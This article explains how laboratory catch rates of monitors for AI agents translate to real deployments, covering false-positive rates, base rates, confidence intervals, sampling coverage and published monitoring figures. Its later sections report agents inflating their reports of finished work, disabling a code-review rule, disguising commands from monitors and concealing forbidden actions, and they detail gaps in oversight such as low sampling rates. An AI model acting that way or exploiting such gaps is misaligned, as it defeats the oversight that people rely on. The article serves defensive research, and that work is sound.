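# Transferring control evaluation catch rates to real AI agent deployments

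## What a laboratory catch rate measures

AI control is an area of AI safety research that aims to prevent AI systems from causing damage even if they are trying to. Much of the work concerns monitoring, in which one AI system does a job, a second checks the record of what it did, and people investigate whatever seems wrong. Researchers test monitoring by having an AI system attempt harm and measuring the percentage of attempts that are caught, known as the catch rate. A company that uses AI systems for real work needs to know what the catch rate will be outside the laboratory, where it can be much lower.

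### Agents, trajectories and monitors

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a language model run in a loop. At each step, the model takes in the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, such as a command to run or an email to send. The surrounding software adds the tool's output to the conversation, and the loop repeats.

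A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls this a transcript or a trace. The guide points out that a test of an agent tests the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls. A catch rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness. The same model produces different trajectories with a different harness, and the monitor may do better or worse on them.

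A monitor is an automated system that scores agent activity for signs of harm. It is often another language model, instructed on what to look for. Pramod and colleagues define a monitor by which parts of the trajectory it receives, how often it produces a score, and how it derives the score from the text. In their experiments, each score is the average of several samples from the monitor, on a scale from 1 to 10. If the score reaches a chosen threshold at any step, the trajectory is flagged.

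*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how frontier developers oversee the agents they use internally. Monitors check the transcripts after the agents have acted. Human reviewers then examine the flagged transcripts, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond.

### How a control evaluation produces its figures

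Nobody can measure a catch rate on ordinary work, because nobody knows which of the unflagged trajectories were harmful. In a control evaluation, researchers therefore give an agent ordinary tasks and, in some runs, have it also pursue a harmful aim, such as spoiling the experiment it is supposed to be running. In another batch of runs, the agent does only honest work. Because the researchers arranged the harm, they know which trajectories are harmful, and they can run the monitor on both batches and compare the results. In a variant that GovAI attributes to both OpenAI and Anthropic, testers construct transcripts containing the kind of action that a misaligned model (one whose aims diverge from its developer's) might take, and check whether the monitor flags them.

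Two figures come out. The catch rate is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless trajectories that it flags. Both move with the threshold, as in this invented evaluation with 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless trajectories:

| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
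| 5 | 92 | 800 | 92% | 8% |
| 7 | 80 | 100 | 80% | 1% |
| 9 | 55 | 10 | 55% | 0.1% |

The monitor is the same in every row, so its makers could truthfully report any catch rate from 55% to 100%. At the setting that catches 100%, it flags every trajectory and is useless. A monitor that flagged 80% of trajectories at random would also catch 80% of the harm, with an 80% false-positive rate. A catch rate is therefore uninformative unless it is reported with either the false-positive rate or the audit budget, which is the number or share of trajectories that people can review. Given a budget, the tester can rank all trajectories by score and send the highest-scoring ones to reviewers until the budget runs out, which sets the threshold.

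Pramod and colleagues follow this practice in a benchmark for misuse, where the harm starts with a user or a compromised tool rather than with the agent. They report the catch rate at a false-positive rate below 10%, reasoning that a company can stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic. Ten percent is reasonable for ranking monitors against each other, but it is unclear whether any company could review one harmless run in ten, and a monitor's catch rate may be much lower at 1% than at 10%.

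They also report the AUC, a summary measure that appears in many monitoring papers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful trajectory gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their monitors that judge the agent's actions did well, reaching 0.95 on one family of attacks and 0.99 on the other. But the AUC pools every possible threshold, including many that no company could use in practice, and readers can't calculate from it what share of harmful trajectories a monitor catches at a 1% false-positive rate.

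The catch rate and the false-positive rate have an advantage over most of the alternatives because neither depends on how the test set mixes harmful and harmless trajectories. The tester computes the catch rate among harmful trajectories only and the false-positive rate among harmless ones only. The basic part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful trajectories and 583 harmless ones, so its base rate, the share of all trajectories that are harmful, is about a half. In real work the base rate is tiny. Precision, the share of flagged trajectories that are harmful, falls sharply when the base rate does. So does the F1 score, which combines precision with the catch rate, and Pramod and colleagues leave it out for that reason. The catch rate can in principle stay the same when the base rate changes, but only if the harmful cases in use are like the ones in the test, which is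 a big assumption.

### Sampling error

Even within the laboratory setting, the measured catch rate is uncertain. If the monitor caught 80 of 100 harmful trajectories, it might have caught 76 or 85 of a different hundred from the same source. This uncertainty is usually expressed as a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated many times and an interval calculated each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate.

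The textbook formula takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 72% to 88% here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations with known true rates to see how well this works. With 100 cases, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula gets worse near the extremes. If a monitor catches all 100 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width at all, as if the testers had established perfection. (A rough rule for that situation puts the lower limit at 1 − 3/n, or 97% for 100 cases.)

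Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p in n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

For 80 catches out of 100, the Wilson interval is about 71% to 87%. A later comparison on synthetic and real evaluation data, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), also chooses the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 264 of 300 true examples, a catch rate of 88% with a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%.

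The false-positive rate also has a confidence interval, and testers have more reason to worry about it than about the catch rate's. If the monitor flags 1 harmless trajectory out of 100, the measured rate is 1%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%, a thirtyfold range. With 100 flags out of 10,000, the interval narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate with useful precision therefore takes thousands of harmless trajectories, even if a hundred harmful ones are enough to measure the catch rate.

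All of these intervals assume independent cases, which agent evaluations often don't have. Anthropic's guide sensibly recommends running each task several times, because a model's output varies from run to run. But ten runs of each of ten harmful tasks are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence, because a monitor that does poorly on a task will probably do poorly on most of its runs. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With m = 10 and a correlation of 0.3 (a guess, for illustration), the hundred trajectories carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the interval around 80% widens to something like 62% to 91%. Even this interval is rough. Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook formula, with the usual adjustment for clustered questions,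 also gave unreliable intervals when there were few data.

A careful tester can deal with all of that, but no interval of this kind accounts for a change of conditions. The range of 71% to 87% reflects only the chance involved in which hundred cases the researchers drew from their own supply, and production work is a different supply. Catching 800 of a thousand laboratory cases would narrow the interval to between 77% and 82%, but would not reduce the uncertainty about production. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because any list of harms is incomplete and a real adversary can be more inventive than the people who wrote the test. GovAI asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble plausible real ones, and warns that the resulting estimates are meaningful only if they do.

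### From the laboratory figure to the end-to-end rate

A flag has value only if the monitor was looking at the trajectory in the first place and somebody afterwards understands what the flag points to. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose that outside evaluators working within AI companies examine whether monitors adequately cover consequential agent activity, whether they reliably flag harm, and whether staff review and escalate the flags properly. Written as probabilities, these questions become a product:

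end-to-end catch rate = coverage × catch rate at the deployed threshold on real work × probability that a reviewer recognises the case in time

The overall catch rate in a deployment is the share of harmful trajectories that the company monitors, flags and recognises soon enough to act. It is the product of three factors: the share of harmful trajectories that are monitored, the share of those that are flagged, and the share of flagged trajectories that reviewers recognise in time. It therefore cannot be higher than the smallest factor. A laboratory catch rate estimates only the second factor, and only if the laboratory used the deployed threshold and cases that resemble real work. The other two factors will usually be below 100%, because some agent activity may go unmonitored and reviewers make mistakes.

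When a company runs several automated filters in a row, the middle factor must count only the harmful trajectories that are still flagged after the last filter. GovAI notes that later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor flagged, and it criticizes Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a human.

A catch also has to come in time. Pramod and colleagues mark a harm window in each harmful trajectory, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, the window runs from message 25 to message 68, and a flag at message 71 comes after the stolen data has left. Ordinary scoring would still count that flag as a catch. When they credited a monitor only if its first flag fell inside the window, every monitor did poorly on attacks in which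 a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The median window was 10 messages long for those attacks and only 2 for the other family of attacks. Offline monitoring starts after the agent has acted, so for some harms it can only limit the consequences.

Each factor in the product is conditional on the one before:

P(monitored | harmful) × P(flagged | harmful and monitored) × P(recognised in time | harmful, monitored and flagged)

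Coverage in the formula means the share of harmful trajectories that a company monitors, which can be very different from the share of all agent activity it monitors. For example, if a company monitors 90% of its agent activity but half of the harmful trajectories occur in the other 10%, coverage is 50%.

The same trouble arises between monitor and reviewer. Suppose that coverage is complete and that half of the harmful trajectories are blatant and half subtle. The monitor flags all of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, and reviewers tested separately on the same mixture recognise the same proportions, so each step averages 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 36%, but the true catch rate is 52%, because both steps catch all of the blatant half and the subtle half adds another 2 points. The reviewers' separate test included many subtle cases that the monitor would never have passed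 to them. On the cases it does pass on, they succeed 87% of the time, and 60% × 87% is 52%. If the reviewers instead recognised all of the subtle cases and 20% of the blatant ones, their average would still be 60% and the product 36%, but the true rate would be 20%. Multiplying separately measured averages can therefore understate or overstate the true rate, and it is safer to measure each step on the cases that the previous step passes on.

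### A running example

It helps to carry one set of numbers through all this. They are hypothetical, and describe no actual company. In one month:

- agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories;
- 10 of those trajectories are harmful;
- the monitor has a laboratory catch rate of 80% at a 1% false-positive rate;
- people can review 200 trajectories.

The base rate is therefore 1 in 100,000, and the audit budget is 1 trajectory in 5,000. The laboratory catch rate of 80% comes from the evaluation in the table above, at threshold 7, and has an interval of about 71% to 87% if the hundred harmful cases were independent. Coverage and the reviewers' success rate have no values yet. The example assumes 10 harmful trajectories, but a real company does not know how many its agents produced last month.

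## Rare harm, large volumes and false alarms

If the running example's figure of ten harmful trajectories a month is right and the laboratory rates hold exactly in deployment, the monitor flags 8 of the ten. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 harmless trajectories, which is about 10,000. That makes roughly 10,008 flagged trajectories a month, and the reviewers can read 200.

### Precision and Bayes' rule

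Precision is the probability that a trajectory is harmful, given that the monitor flagged it. A control evaluation measures the reverse, the probability that the monitor flags a trajectory, given that it is harmful. The two are easy to confuse, and when harm is rare they are nowhere near each other. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(harmful | flagged) = P(flagged | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flagged)

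Every flagged trajectory is either harmful or harmless, so P(flagged) is the sum of those two cases. With c for the catch rate, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate, this gives

precision = cb / (cb + f(1 − b)).

In the running example, cb is 0.8 × 0.00001, or 0.000008, and f(1 − b) is just under 0.01. Precision is therefore about 0.08%, or one real case in every 1,250 flags.

The same rule is easier to apply mentally with odds. The odds that a flagged trajectory is harmful equal the odds before the flag multiplied by c/f. Here c/f is 80, so a flag raises the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,250. The flag is strong evidence by most standards, but harm was very unlikely to begin with. A better catch rate would barely help, because even catching every harmful trajectory would only raise c/f to 100 and precision to 0.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth, with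 the catch rate unchanged, would raise precision to 0.8%.

If the reviewers pick 200 of the 10,008 flagged trajectories at random, they read 2% of them and find 0.16 harmful ones on average. They would find none in about 85% of months, and would catch roughly one every six months, of the sixty or so that occur in that time. The catch rate falls from 80% in the laboratory to 1.6%, even though the monitor performs as well as it did there and the reviewers make no mistakes. Without the monitor, 200 trajectories drawn at random from the whole million would contain only 0.002 harmful ones on average.

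### The same problem in intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems, which scan records of computer activity for signs of a break-in, face the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson asked how low such a system's false-positive rate would have to be for its alarms to be worth reading. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, one security officer who also has other duties, and 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

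If the system detected every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With a detection rate of 70%, which Axelsson thought more realistic, the share would still be 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of alarms would be real even if the system detected every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the false-positive rate, and that the system's makers should judge it against the number of intrusions they expect, because almost any rate looks small when compared with the number of harmless events.

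He also compared this requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some others came close to the required rate, including the best performer in a large evaluation for the US military, but he doubted that the results would generalise to real sites.

Axelsson based his target on his view that an officer who found half of all alarms to be false would soon stop taking any of them seriously. He took this from studies of operators in power stations and factories, because nobody had yet tested it in computer security. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, starts from the resulting dilemma that acting on every alarm is expensive but ignoring the alarms makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

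The base rate in the running example is half of Axelsson's. For half of its flags to be real at a catch rate of 80%, the company would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 125,000. But it may not need half to be real. If it pays people to read 200 trajectories a month, it could reasonably accept 196 false alarms if the other four were attempted sabotage. The audit budget then limits how many trajectories it can check, and its task is to choose the 200 most likely to be sabotage.

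### Raising the threshold to fit the budget

Picking flags at random ignores the monitor's scores. The company can instead raise the threshold until only about 200 trajectories a month exceed it, which means a false-positive rate of 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02%. Some harmful trajectories will fall below the new threshold. Their number depends on the shape of the score distributions, which can't be determined from the laboratory's 80% catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

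A common starting assumption is that harmless scores follow a normal distribution and that harmful scores follow another with the same spread and a higher average. The calculation then goes as follows, with every distance in standard deviations above the harmless average:

1. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie above 2.326, so the laboratory threshold is at 2.326.
2. The monitor catches 80% of harmful trajectories there, so the harmful average must be 0.842 higher, at 3.168.
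3. Only 0.02% of values lie above 3.540, so the new threshold is at 3.540.
4. The new threshold is 0.372 above the harmful average, and about 35% of harmful scores lie above it.

As a formula, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse,

new catch rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old catch rate) + Φ⁻¹(new false-positive rate) − Φ⁻¹(old false-positive rate)).

The catch rate has fallen from 80% to 35%. The 200 reviews now include three or four harmful trajectories, more than twenty times as many as picking flags at random would find. Precision has risen to nearly 2%. Meeting Axelsson's standard of one real case in every two flags would require a threshold so high that, under the same assumption, the catch rate would be about 4%.

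The 35% figure assumes normal distributions with equal variance, and real scores may not be normal. The monitors in the next table all catch 80% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so a laboratory that reported only those two figures could not distinguish between them.

| Assumption about the scores | Catch rate at 0.02% | Harmful trajectories in 200 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above the old threshold carry no further information | 1.6% | 0.16 |
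| Normal, harmful scores half as spread out as harmless ones | 6% | 0.6 |
| Logistic (a bell curve with thicker tails), equal spread | 7% | 0.7 |
| Normal, equal spread | 35% | 3.5 |
| Normal, harmful scores twice as spread out | 59% | 5.9 |
| The 80% score far above every harmless trajectory | 80% | 8 |

Thick tails among harmless trajectories are a serious problem, because a few ordinary runs that look very suspicious will crowd out the real cases. A wide spread among harmful trajectories helps at this end of the scale, because the blatant ones still stand out. The first row shows the worst performance a sensible company should accept. As Axelsson pointed out, anyone can lower a detector's false-positive rate by acting on a random sample of its alarms, so a ranking that does worse than chance is not worth using.

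Testers can narrow the range by reporting results at more thresholds. The invented evaluation caught 55% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where the equal-spread normal assumption predicts 53% and the logistic one 28%. This favours the normal assumption, but the budget requires a false-positive rate five times lower, and a curve that fits at 0.1% may not fit there.

Companies also use a second automated stage to reduce the number of flags. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a filter that removes 95% of what one of its monitors flags, before researchers review about 50 trajectories a week. Such a filter would cut the 10,000 false alarms in the running example to 500, still more than the reviewers can read. If it discarded no harmful trajectories, precision would rise to 1.6%, but filters do discard some. On two occasions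 Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the pipeline failed to surface them. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focuses on more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

### Establishing a very low false-positive rate

A laboratory needs about 15,000 harmless trajectories, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that its monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.02%. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent trajectories is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is 0.0002, that chance falls to 5% at an n of about 15,000. If the monitor raises one false alarm, the laboratory needs about 23,700 trajectories.

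Good monitors will often fail this test. A monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.01%, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms in 15,000 cases. In practice, a convincing test needs several times as many cases, and most evaluations have far fewer than 15,000. A monitor that flagged none of the 583 harmless trajectories in the basic part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues could still have a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would mean about 5,100 false alarms a month in the running example.

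A company can get around this by using its real traffic, which a laboratory doesn't have. Nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the share that the monitor flags is almost exactly the false-positive rate. Pramod and colleagues note this when explaining why a limit on false positives and a limit on total flags are equivalent in practice. The company can therefore score a month of trajectories and set the threshold at the 200th-highest score.

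Real traffic does not reveal the catch rate at that threshold, so evaluators have to measure it in the laboratory by applying the threshold to known harmful cases. If the monitor caught 35 of 100, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from about 26% to 45%. Evaluators also have to choose the threshold using different data from the data in the final measurement. When Pramod and colleagues set thresholds on separate cases instead of choosing the best ones on the test cases, the share of multi-request attacks that one set of monitors first flagged within the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

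### Tied scores

Counting down to the 200th-highest score requires the scores near the top to differ, but language-model monitors often give tied scores there. A monitor that replies with a whole number from 1 to 10 can give a million trajectories only ten different scores. Averaging five replies per trajectory raises that to 46.

Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor flags every harmless trajectory it gives the maximum score, wherever the threshold is set, because the threshold cannot be set above that score. If 5% of harmless trajectories get the maximum score, the false-positive rate cannot fall below 5%. In their benchmark, the lowest possible false-positive rates for two monitors were 63% and 86% on prompt injection attacks, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through a tool. Neither monitor could meet the benchmark's 10% limit, let alone 0.02%. These harmless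 trajectories were hard to classify because they contained the malicious instruction, which the agent had declined to follow, and both monitors judged the content of the conversation rather than what the agent did. But a monitor with a different design also gave the maximum score to about a quarter of the harmless trajectories in the multi-request attacks.

Much smaller floors would still hurt the company in the running example. Suppose the monitor gives the same top score to everything it flags at threshold 9, which is 55% of harmful trajectories and 0.1% of harmless ones. Each month, about 1,000 false alarms would then tie with five or six real cases. The reviewers can check only 200 of these trajectories, so they would have to choose at random. On average, they would review 1.1 harmful trajectories, an effective catch rate of 11% instead of 35%.

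Averaging more replies, or using a second monitor to rank the tied trajectories, can break the ties. Some models in the benchmark mostly avoid ties because their score is the probability they assign to the verdict "unsafe", which varies almost continuously. A finer scale only helps if the extra detail is related to harm, because otherwise the order it gives to tied trajectories is effectively random.

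### Counting actions or trajectories

Many monitors score each action or message separately, but reviewers usually need to see the whole trajectory to make sense of any one of them. One high score is enough to flag a trajectory, so longer trajectories are more likely to cause false alarms.

Take a monitor with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per action, which sounds excellent. If a trajectory has 200 actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one action triggers a false alarm is

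1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%.

A million trajectories would produce about 20,000 false alarms, twice as many as before. With 1,000 actions per trajectory, the false alarm rate per trajectory would be 9.5%. To keep that rate within 0.02% for trajectories of 200 actions, the monitor could raise at most one false alarm per million actions.

False alarms within a trajectory are unlikely to be independent. An agent that legitimately works with passwords all afternoon may set off the same false alarm forty times, while most other agents never set it off. For a given rate per action, the more false alarms cluster, the smaller the share of trajectories that contain one, so 0.01% per action could mean anything from 0.01% to 2% per trajectory. Finding the actual rate requires running the monitor on whole trajectories of realistic length.

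The choice of unit also affects the catch rate, which is usually higher per trajectory than per action. If a harmful trajectory contains five harmful actions and the monitor independently has a 30% chance of catching each, it catches the trajectory 83% of the time. It catches an agent that needs only one harmful action 30% of the time.

Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem, and admitted that he had partly avoided it by treating every ten log records as one event. At his target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, grouping the records this way gives one false alarm a day, while counting each record separately would give ten.

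The unit behind a published figure isn't always clear. Anthropic reports that a monitor that reads one completion (a single stretch of model output) at a time has a catch rate of 96% on one set of test conversations and 72% on a set of single completions. The gap may come partly from the test material and partly from the unit. Anthropic also reports that the monitor flags 1.2% of internal traffic, but the table gives no unit. If the figure refers to completions, and flags were independent, about nine in ten trajectories of 200 completions would contain at least one flag.

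### Misbehaviour observed in real use

The running example's ten harmful trajectories are an assumption, and published observations differ from one another by factors of hundreds or thousands.

The highest figures come from a 2026 study of 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own work. The researchers looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than the record supports, and evading oversight, in which it weakens a check on its work without the user's permission. They wrote a detailed rubric for each behaviour and had a language model apply it to every session. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. A second model, from a different developer, then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn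 it.

Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the public sessions and severe evasion of oversight in 1.9%. In one case, an agent switched off the rule that required someone to review its code, merged the code and switched the rule back on. The agents mostly seem to have been trying to save time. Before skipping a check, they often reasoned that doing so was pragmatic, particularly when they thought the change was small.

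OpenAI's figures for its own internal coding agents are at least a hundred times lower. A language-model monitor reads the full record of what the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and passes the more serious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of trajectories and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 trajectories, and none at the highest level. The flagged behaviour included disguising commands to keep monitors from recognising them and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had found no real case of sabotage or scheming.

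Anthropic reports that, with Mythos Preview in wide use at the company, the monitor that reads completions flagged 1.2% of monitored internal traffic. Another monitor, which also reads the prompts, flagged 0.3% early in the model's internal deployment and 1% later, after Anthropic had switched to a version of the monitor that reasons before giving its verdict. These rates don't measure how much the model misbehaved, because they count first-stage flags, most of which the second stage discards. The increase from 0.3% to 1% can't be read as a trend in misconduct either, because the monitor changed.

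The model's system card, a document published with its release, gives a figure for actual misconduct. According to the monkfrom.earth blog post *Claude Mythos Preview*, the card reports that the model took an action it recognised as forbidden and then tried to conceal it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Anthropic adds that all the severe incidents of reckless task completion it saw, including the apparent cover-ups, involved earlier versions of the model. Fewer than 0.001% means fewer than 10 in a million, which matches the running example. The unit matters here too, because if an interaction is one exchange and a trajectory contains 200 of them, up to 0.2% of trajectories could be affected.

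These rates aren't interchangeable because they measure different things. One research team counted a false claim that tests had passed, OpenAI's severity scale has its own boundaries, and Anthropic's smallest number covers only knowing violations followed by concealment. The choice of rate greatly affects precision. If the harm a company cared about occurred in 1.9% of trajectories, a monitor with a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 61%. If it occurred in 1 in 100,000, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.08%.

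### Why a detected rate is not a base rate

A monitor's flag rate mixes real cases with false alarms:

flag rate = cb + f(1 − b)

In the running example, the flag rate is 1.0008%, and it would be 1% if the agents did no harm. The difference is 8 extra flags a month on top of about 10,000. Chance alone moves the monthly count up or down by about 200, so the company could track its flag rate for years without learning whether its agents had ever done anything wrong. Anthropic's 1.2% is likewise compatible with a great deal of harm or with none.

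Counting only the cases that reviewers confirm removes most of the false alarms, but it leaves out whatever the monitor and reviewers missed. If the agents at two companies behave identically and produce ten harmful trajectories a month at each, a company that samples flags at random expects to confirm 0.16 of them, while one that reads the 200 highest scores expects to confirm 3.5 under the normal assumption. A month with no confirmed cases would be typical at the first company but happen about 1% of the time at the second, so finding none is much weaker evidence at the first company that harm is rare. Statisticians can correct for the monitor's error rates if they know them for real work, but those rates are uncertain here.

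The published studies have biases in both directions. In the study of 8,600 sessions, the second model reviewed only the cases already judged severe, so it could remove false alarms but not add severe cases that the first model had missed. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, which is somewhat reassuring, but employees only report what they notice. Both companies also leave some agent activity unmonitored.

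### Mild misconduct and deliberate sabotage

Skipped tests and exaggerated reports are common enough to count, but their frequency is weak evidence of how often agents attempt sabotage, and there is little reason to expect a fixed ratio between the two. An agent that skips a check to finish sooner is trying to do its task and usually leaves the evidence in plain view, while an agent that meant to sabotage the work would have reason to hide its actions and wait for a good opportunity. A monitor that is good at finding carelessness could therefore be poor at finding sabotage.

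The rates of carelessness and sabotage may also change differently over time. Carelessness occurs at a fairly steady rate because agents meet obstacles every day. Sabotage depends on whether a model has hostile aims, and every copy of a model shares the same training, so the base rate could be zero with one model and substantial with its successor. Anthropic acknowledges that a consistently misaligned model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence that it was aligned.

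Anthropic still gives the record some weight. It argues that its earlier models could not have reliably hidden hostile aims across such heavy use, so the absence of warning signs counts in their favour, and that Mythos Preview is similar enough for some of that reassurance to apply to it too. The argument is fair for a model that makes mistakes when it tries to hide things, but it gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic says it relies on this argument less than before because the jump in capability was unusually large.

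The kind of work matters too. In 2026 Claude models took harmful actions in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic may well be right, but by September it had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after those incidents. OpenAI's months without a highest-level alert also came before one of its internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation.

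Anthropic also describes an experiment in which it trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after the model had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. The pre-deployment audit missed this behaviour, although monitoring detected it. Nothing in Anthropic's current internal use would trigger the behaviour, so a count of harmful trajectories from that model would have stayed at zero until a new tool gave the agents such a file.

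## How much agent activity is monitored at all

The calculations so far assume that the monitor reads every trajectory. This is true in a control evaluation, because the researchers have at most a few thousand trajectories and want a score for each. A company with millions of trajectories may monitor some of its agent activity completely, randomly sample some, and leave the rest unmonitored, either by choice or because nobody connected the monitor to it.

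To account for this, divide the deployment into parts that the company monitors differently, such as coding agents, evaluations and everything else. The share of all harmful trajectories that the monitor reads and flags is then

Σ hᵢ × sᵢ × cᵢ

where hᵢ is the share of all harmful trajectories that occur in part i, sᵢ is the share of trajectories there that the monitor reads, and cᵢ is its catch rate on the ones it reads. An unmonitored part has an s of zero and adds nothing to the sum. If the catch rate is the same everywhere, the formula reduces to coverage times catch rate, the first two factors of the end-to-end rate.

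Companies can publish their sampling rates, s, and sometimes do. But the distribution of harm, h, matters just as much, and nobody can observe it directly. Suppose a company monitors all activity in one part of its deployment, 25% in a second part and 0.2% in a third, and the monitor catches 80% of the harm in what it reads. If 70% of the harm occurs in the first part, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, the company flags 60% of all harm. If instead 10% occurs in the first part and 70% in the third, it flags 12%, with the same monitor and sampling rates.

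### What sampling does to a catch rate

If the company samples 0.2% of the activity in one part of the deployment, a monitor with an 80% catch rate catches 0.16% of the harm in that part (0.8 × 0.002).

If each trajectory is sampled with probability s, the chance of sampling at least one of n harmful trajectories is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. This chance reaches one half when n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − s), which is about 347 harmful trajectories at a sampling rate of 0.2%.

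| Sampling rate | Harm caught by an 80% monitor | Harmful cases needed for an even chance that the monitor reads one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 1 |
| 25% | 20% | 3 |
| 5% | 4% | 14 |
| 0.2% | 0.16% | 347 |
| 0.02% | 0.016% | 3,466 |

At ten harmful trajectories a month, it would take almost three years to accumulate the 347 needed for an even chance that at least one is read, even if all of them fell in the sampled part. An even chance that at least one is flagged requires 433. Both figures assume that each trajectory is sampled independently. If the company samples by user or by project, a hundred harmful trajectories from one user or project count as a single draw.

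Sampling still works well for common behaviour. A 0.2% sample of a million trajectories contains 2,000. If agents evaded oversight in 1.9% of trajectories, the rate of severe cases in the public coding sessions described above, the sample would include about 38 examples, enough to study. If one trajectory in 100,000 were harmful, the sample would include only 0.02 harmful trajectories on average.

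Sampling also saves less than it seems to if reviewers' time is the constraint. In the running example, a 0.2% sample would produce about 20 false alarms a month, which reviewers could easily read, but they would find only 0.016 harmful trajectories on average. Scoring all million trajectories and reading the 200 with the highest scores would find 3.5. The reason to sample is therefore to reduce the cost of running the monitor. A company that can afford a limited number of monitor readings catches the most harmful trajectories by starting with the part of its agent activity where the base rate times the catch rate is highest, and covering that part completely before moving to the next highest. In practice it doesn't know the base rates, so it makes sense to monitor at least a small sample of every part.

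The sampling unit matters here, as it did for false alarms. If the company samples 0.2% of individual tool calls, the monitor has a 33% chance of reading at least one call from a trajectory of 200. That helps only if the harm is visible in what the monitor reads. If a harmful act takes one call and leaves no trace in the rest of the conversation, a monitor that reads only the sampled call still has a 0.2% chance of seeing it. A monitor that also receives the conversation up to the sampled call can notice earlier harm, but not anything the agent does later.

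### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026, covering information up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the rates at which the company's two offline monitors read internal traffic. The monitor that reads only completions uses Claude Opus 4.6, and the one that also reads prompts uses Opus 4.8.

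| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Completion only | 100% |
| Completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent harnesses | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
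| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The highest rate is five thousand times the lowest. The order makes sense, since a coding agent changing important systems can do more damage than a model answering a question. About half of the text from agent harnesses reaches the second monitor at some point. That is more than you might expect from the 25% rate for impactful calls, presumably because each sampled call includes earlier parts of the conversation.

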